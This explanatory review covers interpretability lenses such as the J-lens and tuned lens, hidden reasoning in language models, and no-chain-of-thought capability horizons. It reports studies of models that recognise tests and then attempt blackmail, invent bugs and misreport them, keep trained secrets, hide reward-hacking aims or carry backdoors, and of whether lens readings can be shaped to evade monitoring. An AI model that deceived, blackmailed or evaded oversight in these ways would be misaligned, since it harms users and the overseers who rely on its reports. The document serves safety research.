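| J-lens | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

The logit lens ranks "key" first only because it reads the vector in the wrong coordinates. The tuned lens ranks "the" first, the model's most likely next token. The J-lens ranks "door" first, which the model would probably produce one step later, after "the".

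Gurnee and colleagues found a similar disagreement in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answer to one of their prompts is "red", and to reach it the model has to work out that the question is about Mars, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They number layers by percentage of the model's depth, from 0 to 100. Going up through the layers, the J-lens's top word was "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards.

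### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens gave "red" so early because it is trained to predict the model's final output. If a vector contains evidence of Mars and of a question about colour, the best prediction of that output is "red". Training therefore rewards the lens for predicting "red" and penalises it for showing "Mars", even if "Mars" describes what the layer has computed so far. In effect, the lens can do some of the later layers' computation.

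Nanda explains the difference between the tuned lens and the J-lens by comparing two ways to approximate a function. The tuned lens fits a predictor, which picks up everything that tends to go with a concept, including conclusions the network has not yet computed. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures only the effect of a very small increase in the concept. Across 1,000 unrelated passages, slightly increasing "Mars" mostly makes the word "Mars" more likely. It makes "red" more likely only in the few passages about colour, and averaging mostly removes that effect.

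To test this more widely, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model needs an intermediate word that it doesn't write. The sets included arithmetic, rhymes planned in advance and questions in other languages. Each lens was scored by how high it ranked the intermediate word at its best layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens by a small margin on two and a large margin on four. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost none of the intermediate words on the two sets where the next token was just a full stop or a line break, as one would expect of a lens that shows the next token.

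The tuned lens has a different problem in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that its matrix A_ℓ does almost nothing there, and that its advantage over the logit lens comes entirely from the fixed vector b_ℓ. Since b_ℓ is the same for every input, the gain in those layers reflects which tokens are common in general rather than anything in the particular input.

When they instead scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. So the tuned lens estimates what the model will say next, while the J-lens estimates what it is disposed to say at some point. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognise danger, also warns against reading its output as a prediction of the next token.

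A laboratory that has already saved the final logits learns little more from the top word of a tuned-lens reading, which mostly repeats at an earlier layer what those logits show. A J-lens reading can include words that rank low in the logits at every position, whether or not the model would have written them in a longer reply. The exact tuned-lens scores can still contain more information than the top word, as the Apple study of vision-language models showed.

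### The J-space and the link to speech

Each token has one direction in the middle layer that most raises its J-lens score. These directions are the rows of the matrix W_U J_ℓ, and Gurnee and colleagues call them J-lens vectors. There are far more of them than the stream has dimensions, so in most layers combining enough of them can produce nearly any vector. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. The J-space part of a vector is the nearest such point, and the remainder is the rest of the vector.

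By this definition, most of what the network computes lies outside the J-space. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's vectors. Its contents were interpretable only in a band of layers from about 38 to 92. Below the band the readings were noise, and above it they turned into the next token. The researchers don't know whether the early layers lack content the model could put into words or hold it in a form the lens can't read.

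Researchers tested the link between the J-space and the model's output by changing the vectors. They asked the model to think of an item from a category and then name it in one word. For a sport, it answered "Soccer", and the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They then removed the vector's component along the "Soccer" direction, added an equal amount along the "Rugby" direction, and let the forward pass continue. The model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs on 88% of trials. None of the new words had been in the top ten before the swap.

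This alone doesn't show that the J-space is special, because any direction that encodes rugby might have worked as well. To get a representation of each concept without using the lens, the researchers recorded the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance. Swapping that part put the new word in the top five on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 5%. When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens scores at their original values, so that later layers couldn't rebuild the concept in the J-space, the effect of swapping the remainder fell to zero.

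The researchers scaled every change to the same size before comparing them, which enlarged the J-space part relative to the rest of the concept. The result therefore compares directions and doesn't measure how much each part contributes without intervention. It also doesn't show that the rest is unused, since the network may use it for tasks other than naming the concept.

Part of the link to speech also follows from how the J-lens is defined. A J-lens vector is a direction that makes its word more likely on average, so adding the "Rugby" vector should favour "Rugby". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some such relationship. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel centres his criticism on it in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026), arguing that a method that works backwards from reports will find things the model can report. He is mainly objecting to the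 comparison with human consciousness, but his point applies here too.

A different swap is harder to explain in this way. The model completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". The "ant" vector should make the word "ant" more likely, but the model never wrote it, so a later part of the network must have used the new animal to look up the number of legs. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps like this gave the intended answer on 70% of 50 prompts. The same swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often. This is the best evidence that the J-lens finds directions the network uses, and not just patterns that accompany the output.

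### How far to trust a reading

All three lenses show only single tokens, so a concept without a one-token name appears in pieces or not at all. The J-lens showed "black" when Claude was considering blackmail in a test scenario, and "phot" for photosynthesis. Barez and colleagues point out that a reader who sees only "photo" can't tell photoperiodism from any other word that begins the same way.

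To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that end just before the word would appear, then averaged the model's vectors at that point. The template lens could show "blackmail" as a whole word, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

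A ranked list also leaves out how the words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean the model has computed how many legs a spider has, or only that all three ideas are active. A list with "deceive" in it doesn't show whether the model intends to deceive someone, suspects someone is deceiving it, or has just read the word.

A lens can also rank words highly for no good reason. Gurnee and colleagues report that they couldn't make sense of the top words at some positions and layers, and they haven't measured how often this happens. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared models containing a hidden backdoor with the original model, and used lenses to turn the differences in weights into ranked words. Within single layers, the J-lens gave the backdoor's word a better typical rank than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. When they combined the layers, the J-lens rarely helped,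 because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

A refinement called the J++-lens worked better. It takes a separate average for each of eight groups of similar vectors, rather than one average over all positions. It then weights the groups by how well they reveal known intermediate steps in a set of practice questions. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings, but unlike the J-lens, it requires questions with labelled answers.

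Even when the lens works, a researcher has to know which words to look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether J-lens readings could predict when a specially trained model would write a certain marker. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The median score over four benchmarks was 0.531 with a word list from Anthropic and 0.717 with a longer list, with the lens and model unchanged.

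Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there. He therefore thinks it is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model but less so for confirming them. He recommends it for the early, exploratory stage of an investigation. His team repeated several of the paper's experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on only 25 passages, and got broadly similar results.

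Other comparisons have been less favourable to the J-lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts on which Minerva-7B had the true answer among the top ten words of a middle layer but suppressed it in its reply. In the later middle layers, the J-lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. On the four that only the J-lens found, it ranked the true answer eighth or ninth and the logit lens ranked it between 17th and 21st, so a slightly different cutoff would have changed the count. In the early layers, each lens found some prompts that the other missed, which looks like noise.

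Other models may not have the same band of useful layers as Sonnet 4.5. Hoel cites an early analysis of open models, done outside Anthropic, that found no sharp division into early, middle and late layers. Gurnee and colleagues say that the change between these groups is more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers made it look sharper than it is. A laboratory that fits a J-lens to a new model will therefore have to find that model's useful layers.

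In an independent comparison of the two lenses on GPT-2, the J-lens did clearly worse. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers, and its one win was a rank of 220 against 221. Increasing the number of sequences used for the fit from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence improved the early-layer ranks by a factor of up to 20, but the J-lens still did worse at every layer.

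Much of this agrees with the original paper, in which the J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token. GPT-2 is also the model on which nostalgebraist first showed that the logit lens works. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, even though its average includes effects on later positions. This is a reason not to treat its top words as a forecast of particular upcoming text, at least in small models. The test didn't look for unspoken intermediate steps, where the J-lens did best in Claude. These models have at most 355 million parameters and may not carry out many such steps in a single pass. So far, the evidence that the J-lens can find them comes from much larger models.

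## What lenses find that the model does not say

Several experiments have used a lens to recover something that the model's own text left out. A laboratory that never lets its model write could repeat only the experiments that applied the lens to text the researchers had prepared, because the others required the model to generate a reply first.

### Models trained to keep a secret

To test whether a method can uncover secrets, researchers need a model whose secret they already know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made 20 such models from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Each plays a version of the party game Taboo, giving hints about a secret noun without saying it. The noun never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints in them. In the model whose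 secret was "smile", the logit lens gave that word a high probability around layers 30 to 37, often at ordinary words such as "a" and "the".

The researchers asked each model for a hint in ten different ways. They averaged the logit lens's probabilities at layer 32 over the whole reply and excluded any word the model had written. The top remaining word was the secret in 16.5% of replies, and 35% of the models had at least one such reply. When any of the top five words could match, these figures rose to 35% and 75%.

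Asking for the secret outright never worked, but two other methods that used only text did better than the lens's single best guess. A second language model that read the hints named the secret in 54.5% of replies, and at least once for 95% of the models. The other method was prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer (for example, "My secret word is") and letting the model continue. After three rounds of the game, prefilling revealed the secret in 57.5% of attempts. All the lens readings came from replies the model had generated, so they don't show what a lens would find without such replies.

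Later the same year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) took their readings from the prompt in a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first again had a secret word. The second gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. The third followed an instruction, such as replying in Polish, but refused to reveal it. The researchers had put this instruction in the prompt in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

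A smaller language model acted as an auditor. It received one prompt and one reply, sometimes along with the logit lens's top words, and tried to guess the secret. The researchers took those words from fixed positions in the prompt, such as "I" and "my" for the gender secret. When the prompt was a direct demand for the secret, the reply was usually a refusal with no clues. The figures below are percentages of correct guesses, except in the last column, which gives a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

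| Prompt | What the auditor received | Secret word | User's gender | Encoded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Prompt and reply | 42% | 52% | 24 |
| Ordinary question | Prompt, reply and logit lens words | 84% | 68% | 19 |
| Direct demand | Prompt and reply | 1% | 50% | 13 |
| Direct demand | Prompt, reply and logit lens words | 4% | 66% | 21 |
| Direct demand | Prompt, reply and a prefilled answer | 4% | 95% | 96 |

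The gender result is the best evidence here for a laboratory that forbids generation. The auditor did no better than chance (50%) with the refusals, but words read from the prompt raised its accuracy to 66%. For the secret word, the lens doubled the auditor's success when the user asked for a hint, but was almost useless when the user demanded the word. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a demand without retrieving its secret. The encoded instruction is a weaker test because it was in the prompt, and anyone who recognised Base64 could have decoded it.

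Prefilling did far better than the lens on two of the three secrets, and it may not need generation either. The best opening for the gender secret ended with "The gender I've concluded for you is:". The researchers let the model continue from there, but the next word would probably be the answer. A laboratory could put the same opening in a fixed input and read the answer from the final logits, without a lens. The encoded instruction is several words long, so one next-token prediction would reveal only its beginning.

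In an earlier draft of this study, the researchers trained the word and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the lens unrealistically effective for the secret word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. The 20 models in the first study were trained only on game conversations, so the lens's success rates there may be too high for the same reason.

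### Silent tasks during copying

A lens can also show a topic that the prompt tells the model to think about while writing something else. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the J-lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". The top token was "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. In the last few layers, the top token changed to "edly", the next token of the copy.

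When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then in later layers "nine" and then "seven". In both cases, the copied sentence did not mention the other task.

Over many trials, the target word almost never reached the top of the J-lens without an instruction. With an instruction, it did so on a substantial fraction of trials, and generally more often in larger models. But for both sums and categories such as fruit, just mentioning the target in the prompt worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it. "Orange" in a reading is therefore weak evidence that the model is concentrating on oranges.

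These readings came from text the model had generated, but that text was a copy of a sentence the researchers had chosen, so a laboratory could put the finished copy in its prepared input and get the same readings from one pass. In a third task, the researchers read the lens on the prompt itself. They told the model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, and at the end of a 40-character line the J-lens showed "forty", with 39 and 41 nearby.

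The same counting task shows that a lens can miss information the model is using. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage with lines of a set width, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but the J-lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When they asked for the length of a line in a similar passage, the model answered "46" and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. A laboratory that uses fixed inputs can use this effect by putting a question before the text it wants the model to read. A word's absence from the lens is also poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

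### Signs that the model recognises a test

Models sometimes behave well because they realise that someone is testing them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this in a well-known test in which an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the mention of the affair, then "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. Early in the prompt, it also showed "fake" and "fictional". The researchers took all these readings on a fixed input, before the model wrote anything.

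To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words. The unaltered model called the scenario a test in the written reasoning of 71% of its replies and attempted blackmail in none of 180. After the removal, it called the scenario a test in 3% of replies and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for the model's restraint, but not the only one, since the altered model still usually declined on ethical grounds.

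In this case, the model would usually have written what the lens found. That makes the result useful to a laboratory that does not let the model generate text, because applying the lens to the prompt gave some of the same information as the reply.

The full list of words is harder to interpret. Just before the model's turn, it included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". These words would fit a model that was planning to kill someone, but equally one that was rejecting such a plan or recognising the plot of a thriller. None of the 180 unaltered replies attempted even blackmail.

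In another experiment, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then prefilled its answer with the option it had rejected. Immediately after "Option A" or "Option B", the J-lens gave "BUT", in capitals, a much higher score than when the prefilled answer matched the model's choice. The model's text would have hidden this difference. When allowed to continue, the model argued for the imposed option in 88% of cases and never went back to argue for its own.

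The reading that showed "BUT" came from a fixed input, so it would still be available if generation were banned. The word alone doesn't identify the objection, though. The researchers could interpret it because they had already asked the model what it preferred.

Some of the paper's most striking examples depended on generated text. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in the core of an operating system and switched to inventing one. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the plan changed and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. A laboratory that never let its model generate text would have no such transcript from that model, but it could run the model on a transcript produced by another.

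### Models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens on two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. The first was trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then learned to cheat when it was rewarded for passing tests. This made it misaligned in other ways too. Later safety training improved its behaviour in chat but not in agentic coding tasks.

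The team compared saved versions from these three stages with a normal model. They ran all four on 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the J-lens's top ten. One prompt was a request for a function to check credit card numbers. The normal model's top words included "code" and "request", while those of the other three included "fake", "fraud" and "secretly". Over all 40 prompts, the normal model's top ten contained almost no such words.

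The researchers compared readings at the colon before the reply, at an "I" that they had written as the reply's first word, and in the first 20 tokens that the model generated. The signal was strongest at "I" and weaker in the generated text, so the strongest reading from this model did not require it to generate any text.

The second model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training, and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes on the assumption that reward models would score them higher. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" often appeared in the J-lens's top 25, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens found neither word at the same positions.

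Both experiments kept the inputs the same and changed the model, so differences in the readings come from the model. It is less clear what the words reveal. In the cheating model, "fake" and similar words were already common after it had read the documents, before any training had rewarded it for cheating, so they may partly reflect a subject it had read a lot about rather than an intention. The secret-word models had a similar problem when they were trained only on the game.

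The researchers also knew which words to count because they knew what each model had learned. Someone examining an unknown model would see "reward" and "bias" listed with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have to guess that the first two were important.

### A correct count behind a wrong answer

The text can also leave out a correct answer when a model makes a mistake. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) had models complete 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common. They took the most probable next token after a single forward pass as the model's answer. The models were from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", while Llama-3.2-3B spread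 its answers almost evenly.

The middle layers nevertheless contained the count. In most layers, linear probes trained on the vector at the word's last token gave the right number more than 80% of the time for words they had never seen. They could be right even when the model's answer was wrong. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so some of the information seems not to reach that point.

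Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and its feed-forward block by about 8. They conclude that the late layers suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed.

The evidence that the count is present is stronger than the evidence that it is suppressed. The researchers followed the gap only on prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be more likely than the right one by the last layer. The gap can also widen because the wrong answer gains probability, even if the right one loses none. A separate test gives some support for suppression. When the researchers copied the output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a prompt with the correct answer into a prompt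 with a different answer, the correct answer became less likely instead of more likely.

This study also shows that what researchers find can depend on how they read the model. The count came from probes, which needed about a thousand labelled words for each possible number. The logit lens needs no labels, but here the researchers used it only to track the probabilities of answers they had already chosen to compare.

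### Whether a model can shape what a lens shows

If a model can control its lens readings, people should trust them less, but the model could also use them to communicate. Models showed partial control in the copying experiments. When Gurnee and colleagues told models that a topic was irrelevant to the task, the topic appeared in the J-lens less often than when the prompt only mentioned it, but more often than when the prompt left it out. Forbidding models to think about the topic had little effect.

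Researchers told a model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence. The J-lens showed "bridge" anyway, along with "damn". Across 40 topics, "damn" appeared on 82% of trials when the model was told not to think about the topic, and on none when it was told to think about it. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model is detecting its own failure, but note that the instruction itself might produce the word.

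A model can also put a label in the J-lens without changing how it represents the text. The researchers showed a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose in the J-lens, but the output of a probe for the code's real language hardly changed, after they had removed the part of the probe that lay in the J-space. Someone who relied on the J-lens alone might have concluded that the model had mistaken the language.

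In all these cases, the model was following an instruction in the prompt. The experiments did not test whether a model could change its readings on its own initiative to mislead the people studying it.

Training can change the readings more reliably. The J-lens measures what a model is disposed to say, so Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that training a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it might also change how it behaves when nobody does. They call this counterfactual reflection training and tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5 in four steps:

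1. They started the model on 10,000 tasks and stopped each one at a random point.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the original model write an answer using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave.
4. They trained the model to give that answer without seeing the principles. No other part of the transcript counted towards the training.

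In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. In the first, the model continued 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and it had to write a progress report. The reports were scored from 0, a full admission, to 1, presenting the invented bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the second, the model was given hidden instructions to deceive the user in 100 role-play scenarios, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

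Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had also become more common in the J-lens. The researchers read the lens over the test prompts before the model wrote anything, so a laboratory using fixed inputs would have seen the change too. When they removed the directions for 176 such words, the dishonesty score in the first test rose back to 0.22, almost its original level. The same removal had no effect on the untrained model. In the second test, removing the directions for 63 words raised the score from 0.05 to 0.23, which restored only part of the deception.

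In this experiment, the new words in the lens appeared alongside better behaviour and partly caused it. That may not hold for every kind of training. The second test suggests that some of the improvement came from changes that the selected words didn't capture, and the same could be true of a harmful change. A laboratory that forbids generation could see the new words appear, but it couldn't repeat the removal test, which requires output from the altered model.

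## How much continuation and reasoning one forward pass holds

A laboratory that reads a single pass over a prepared input gets neither the model's continuation nor any written reasoning. It loses little if the model has already settled the rest of its reply before the first word, or if the model can solve hard problems without writing anything down. So far, researchers have found little sign that models settle a reply that early, but during 2026 models became able to solve much harder problems without written reasoning.

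### How far ahead a vector reaches

No one can predict a model's whole reply with certainty from one forward pass, because the program usually draws each token at random. In the toy example, "the" follows "the key opens" 72% of the time. If the most likely token had that same probability at each of the next eight steps, a reply would contain the most likely token at all eight only about 7% of the time (0.72⁸).

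A network can still compute something about later text before producing it. Gurnee and colleagues' test prompts for the J-lens included rhymes, where the word that ends a line has to affect the words leading up to it. The earlier *Future Lens* (Pal and colleagues, 2023) suggested that the vectors at one token carry information about the text that follows.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, measured how far ahead this information reaches. Their tool, Tele-Lens, works much like the tuned lens, but it also takes a distance of one to eight tokens as input. They trained it to predict the token that far ahead in reasoning the model had written.

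They tested Qwen3-32B, an open model, and a smaller model on 12 kinds of task. They had trained the smaller model on these tasks until it reasoned briefly and decisively, so that it would show about as much planning as anyone could expect to find. They counted a prediction as correct if the real token was among the lens's top five.

For the smaller model, accuracy was above 50% for each of the next two tokens and generally fell with distance. The model ordinarily predicts the first of these tokens anyway, so the lens adds only about one token. It predicted further ahead only where the reasoning followed a regular pattern, such as counting digits one by one. Accuracy for Qwen3-32B was much lower on every task.

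These results are a lower limit on what the network has computed. The lens read one layer's vector at one position, but the model can use every earlier position through attention. A different lens might also recover more.

### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

A model's vectors could encode its answer in advance without encoding the words that lead to it. To test this, Xu and colleagues also trained Tele-Lens to predict the final answer from vectors at each point in the reasoning. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence, which it did by counting in text. Just before the smaller model counted the last digit, the lens gave the correct answer an average probability of 51%, no better than guessing. Just after, it gave 97%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 51% and 94%. The prompt contained the whole sequence from the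 start, so the network had the information it needed but had not yet done the count.

On easier questions from a test of common sense, by contrast, the lens often revealed the answer within the first few tokens of the reasoning, well before the model wrote it. But on almost all tasks, these early readings were less accurate than the model's answers without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan. When confidence in the lens reading was very high within the first five tokens, the researchers stopped the reasoning and had Qwen3-32B answer at once. This happened on 16% of the common-sense questions and never on the digit-counting task. Stopping early lowered average accuracy over all tasks by only 0.03 percentage points.

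A laboratory therefore can't expect to recover an unwritten chain of thought from the vectors at the end of a question, because for hard problems most of that reasoning doesn't exist yet. The laboratory could instead include written reasoning in the prepared text. If another model had written out the digit count, one pass over the question and the count would probably produce the answer. But that reasoning would reveal little about how the model under study thinks, because another model wrote it.

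### How hard a problem a model can solve without writing

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a post by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, reports the broadest measurements of what models can do without a chain of thought. It summarises the paper *Think Fast* (2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Redwood Research and several other groups. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Their prompts and output rules stopped the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

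They measured the difficulty of a question by how long a person takes to solve it with pencil, paper and a calculator. Some of these times came from people, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. For each model, the researchers then fitted a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · ln t + b)))

The slope a is negative because longer tasks are harder. The probability is one half when a · ln t + b = 0, and that value of t is the model's 50% time horizon. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. A second measure of difficulty was the fewest tokens of written reasoning that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve each question. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

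The time horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The evaluation organisation METR found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models are allowed to reason in text. The two trends diverged after GPT-4 because, according to Ward and colleagues, most later gains came from written reasoning.

Some tasks in the suite don't test a single pass because they require a longer answer or several turns. A model that writes even a short program can use the first lines to help with the rest. The three-minute figure comes from 32 benchmarks with short answers, which a later post by members of the team describes as single-token. Its confidence interval runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

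The horizon also reflects memory as well as reasoning, because some questions ask for facts. The models might do better with other prompts. Ward and colleagues think three minutes could be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term plans to gain power.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

From data up to April 2026, the team had predicted a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably passed that within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the suite's benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. With so few questions hard enough to make it fail, the curve has almost nothing to fix its position. The post therefore gives several estimates, all for single-token answers:

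| Benchmarks used | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 single-token benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
| The same 31, plus ten imaginary ones | 19 minutes |
| Only those that Astra had not nearly mastered | 9 minutes |

The imaginary benchmarks contain tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and the post assumes that Astra would fail all of them. This gives a confidence interval of eight minutes to an hour, and the post's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The post also notes that the UK AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

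One commenter objected that nothing in the data supports a score of zero on two-hour tasks, and that Astra might well succeed on about half of them. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, but any horizon it had would be above eight minutes. The objection seems right about the upper end of the range, which depends almost entirely on the invented scores.

The horizon is also much shorter if the model must succeed more than half the time. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the fitted slope is −0.554. Requiring 80% success therefore multiplies the horizon by exp(ln 4 / −0.554), or about 0.08, which reduces it to a minute and a half. Results vary greatly by task. Astra scored 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, but it solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKens, a similar number puzzle.

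In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, Subramani tested questions in which each fact leads to the next, which is closer to a chain of thought. In one group, the model had to find the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani asked for a one-word answer with no reasoning, and varied how the question identified the city.

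| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| By the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| By the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a fact that the network has to retrieve before it can start on the next. Subramani estimates from 24 such prompts, with at least 20 attempts each, that Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, two or three. The test was informal, but he wrote many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training. He also thinks that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra often missed. A horizon of 15 minutes or more therefore doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person does in that time.

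Researchers can also improve the answers by adding irrelevant text to the input. When the testers put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics question, Astra's score rose from 77% to about 89%. Scores on most other benchmarks changed little, and the score on one set of questions about scheming fell. Each number adds a position where the network can do more computation, and later positions can use the results through attention. A laboratory that allows only fixed inputs could also add this filler, since it is known in advance.

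### Counting the steps in one pass

Extra positions let a network do more calculations in parallel, but each position still passes through the same number of layers. When each step of a problem needs the result of the previous one, the number of steps matters more than the total amount of work. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this idea into a measurement.

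They describe the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output, so operations that can happen at the same time count only once. For example, the logit for "the" in the toy model, (−1)h₁ + (−2)h₂, has a depth of two because the two multiplications can happen together and the addition follows. With 4,096 entries instead of two, the multiplications still take one step, but the additions take 12, because adding numbers in pairs halves how many remain each time and 2¹² = 4,096.

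Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a point people can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens. When the model writes a chain of thought, each new token starts the count again, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass. With L layers, T tokens and vectors of D entries, it grows no faster than

O(L(log T + log D))

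where the O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The log D comes from sums over a vector's entries, the log T from attention's sums over positions, and the L from the layers running one after another.

For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the text's length in tokens. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17, so the limit is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of a prepared text raises this limit by only 20 steps. Filler can therefore give a network much more room for parallel work while barely lengthening the chain of steps it can carry out.

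### What a limit on depth rules out

If a task needs more than 11,662 operations in strict sequence, Gemma 3 27B can't do it in one pass, regardless of its training or prompt. But researchers seldom know how many sequential operations a task requires. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve efficiently step by step are beyond any circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. One is planning a series of actions with uncertain results. This result is about problems that keep getting larger, so it doesn't show that any particular plan is too long for a particular model.

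A network can also avoid steps by having memorised the result of a long calculation or by comparing many options in parallel. But the 11,662 operations amount to far fewer steps of reasoning, since most of them go into sums like the one behind a logit. Subramani's four or five facts in a row give a better idea of how much connected reasoning a current model can fit into one forward pass.

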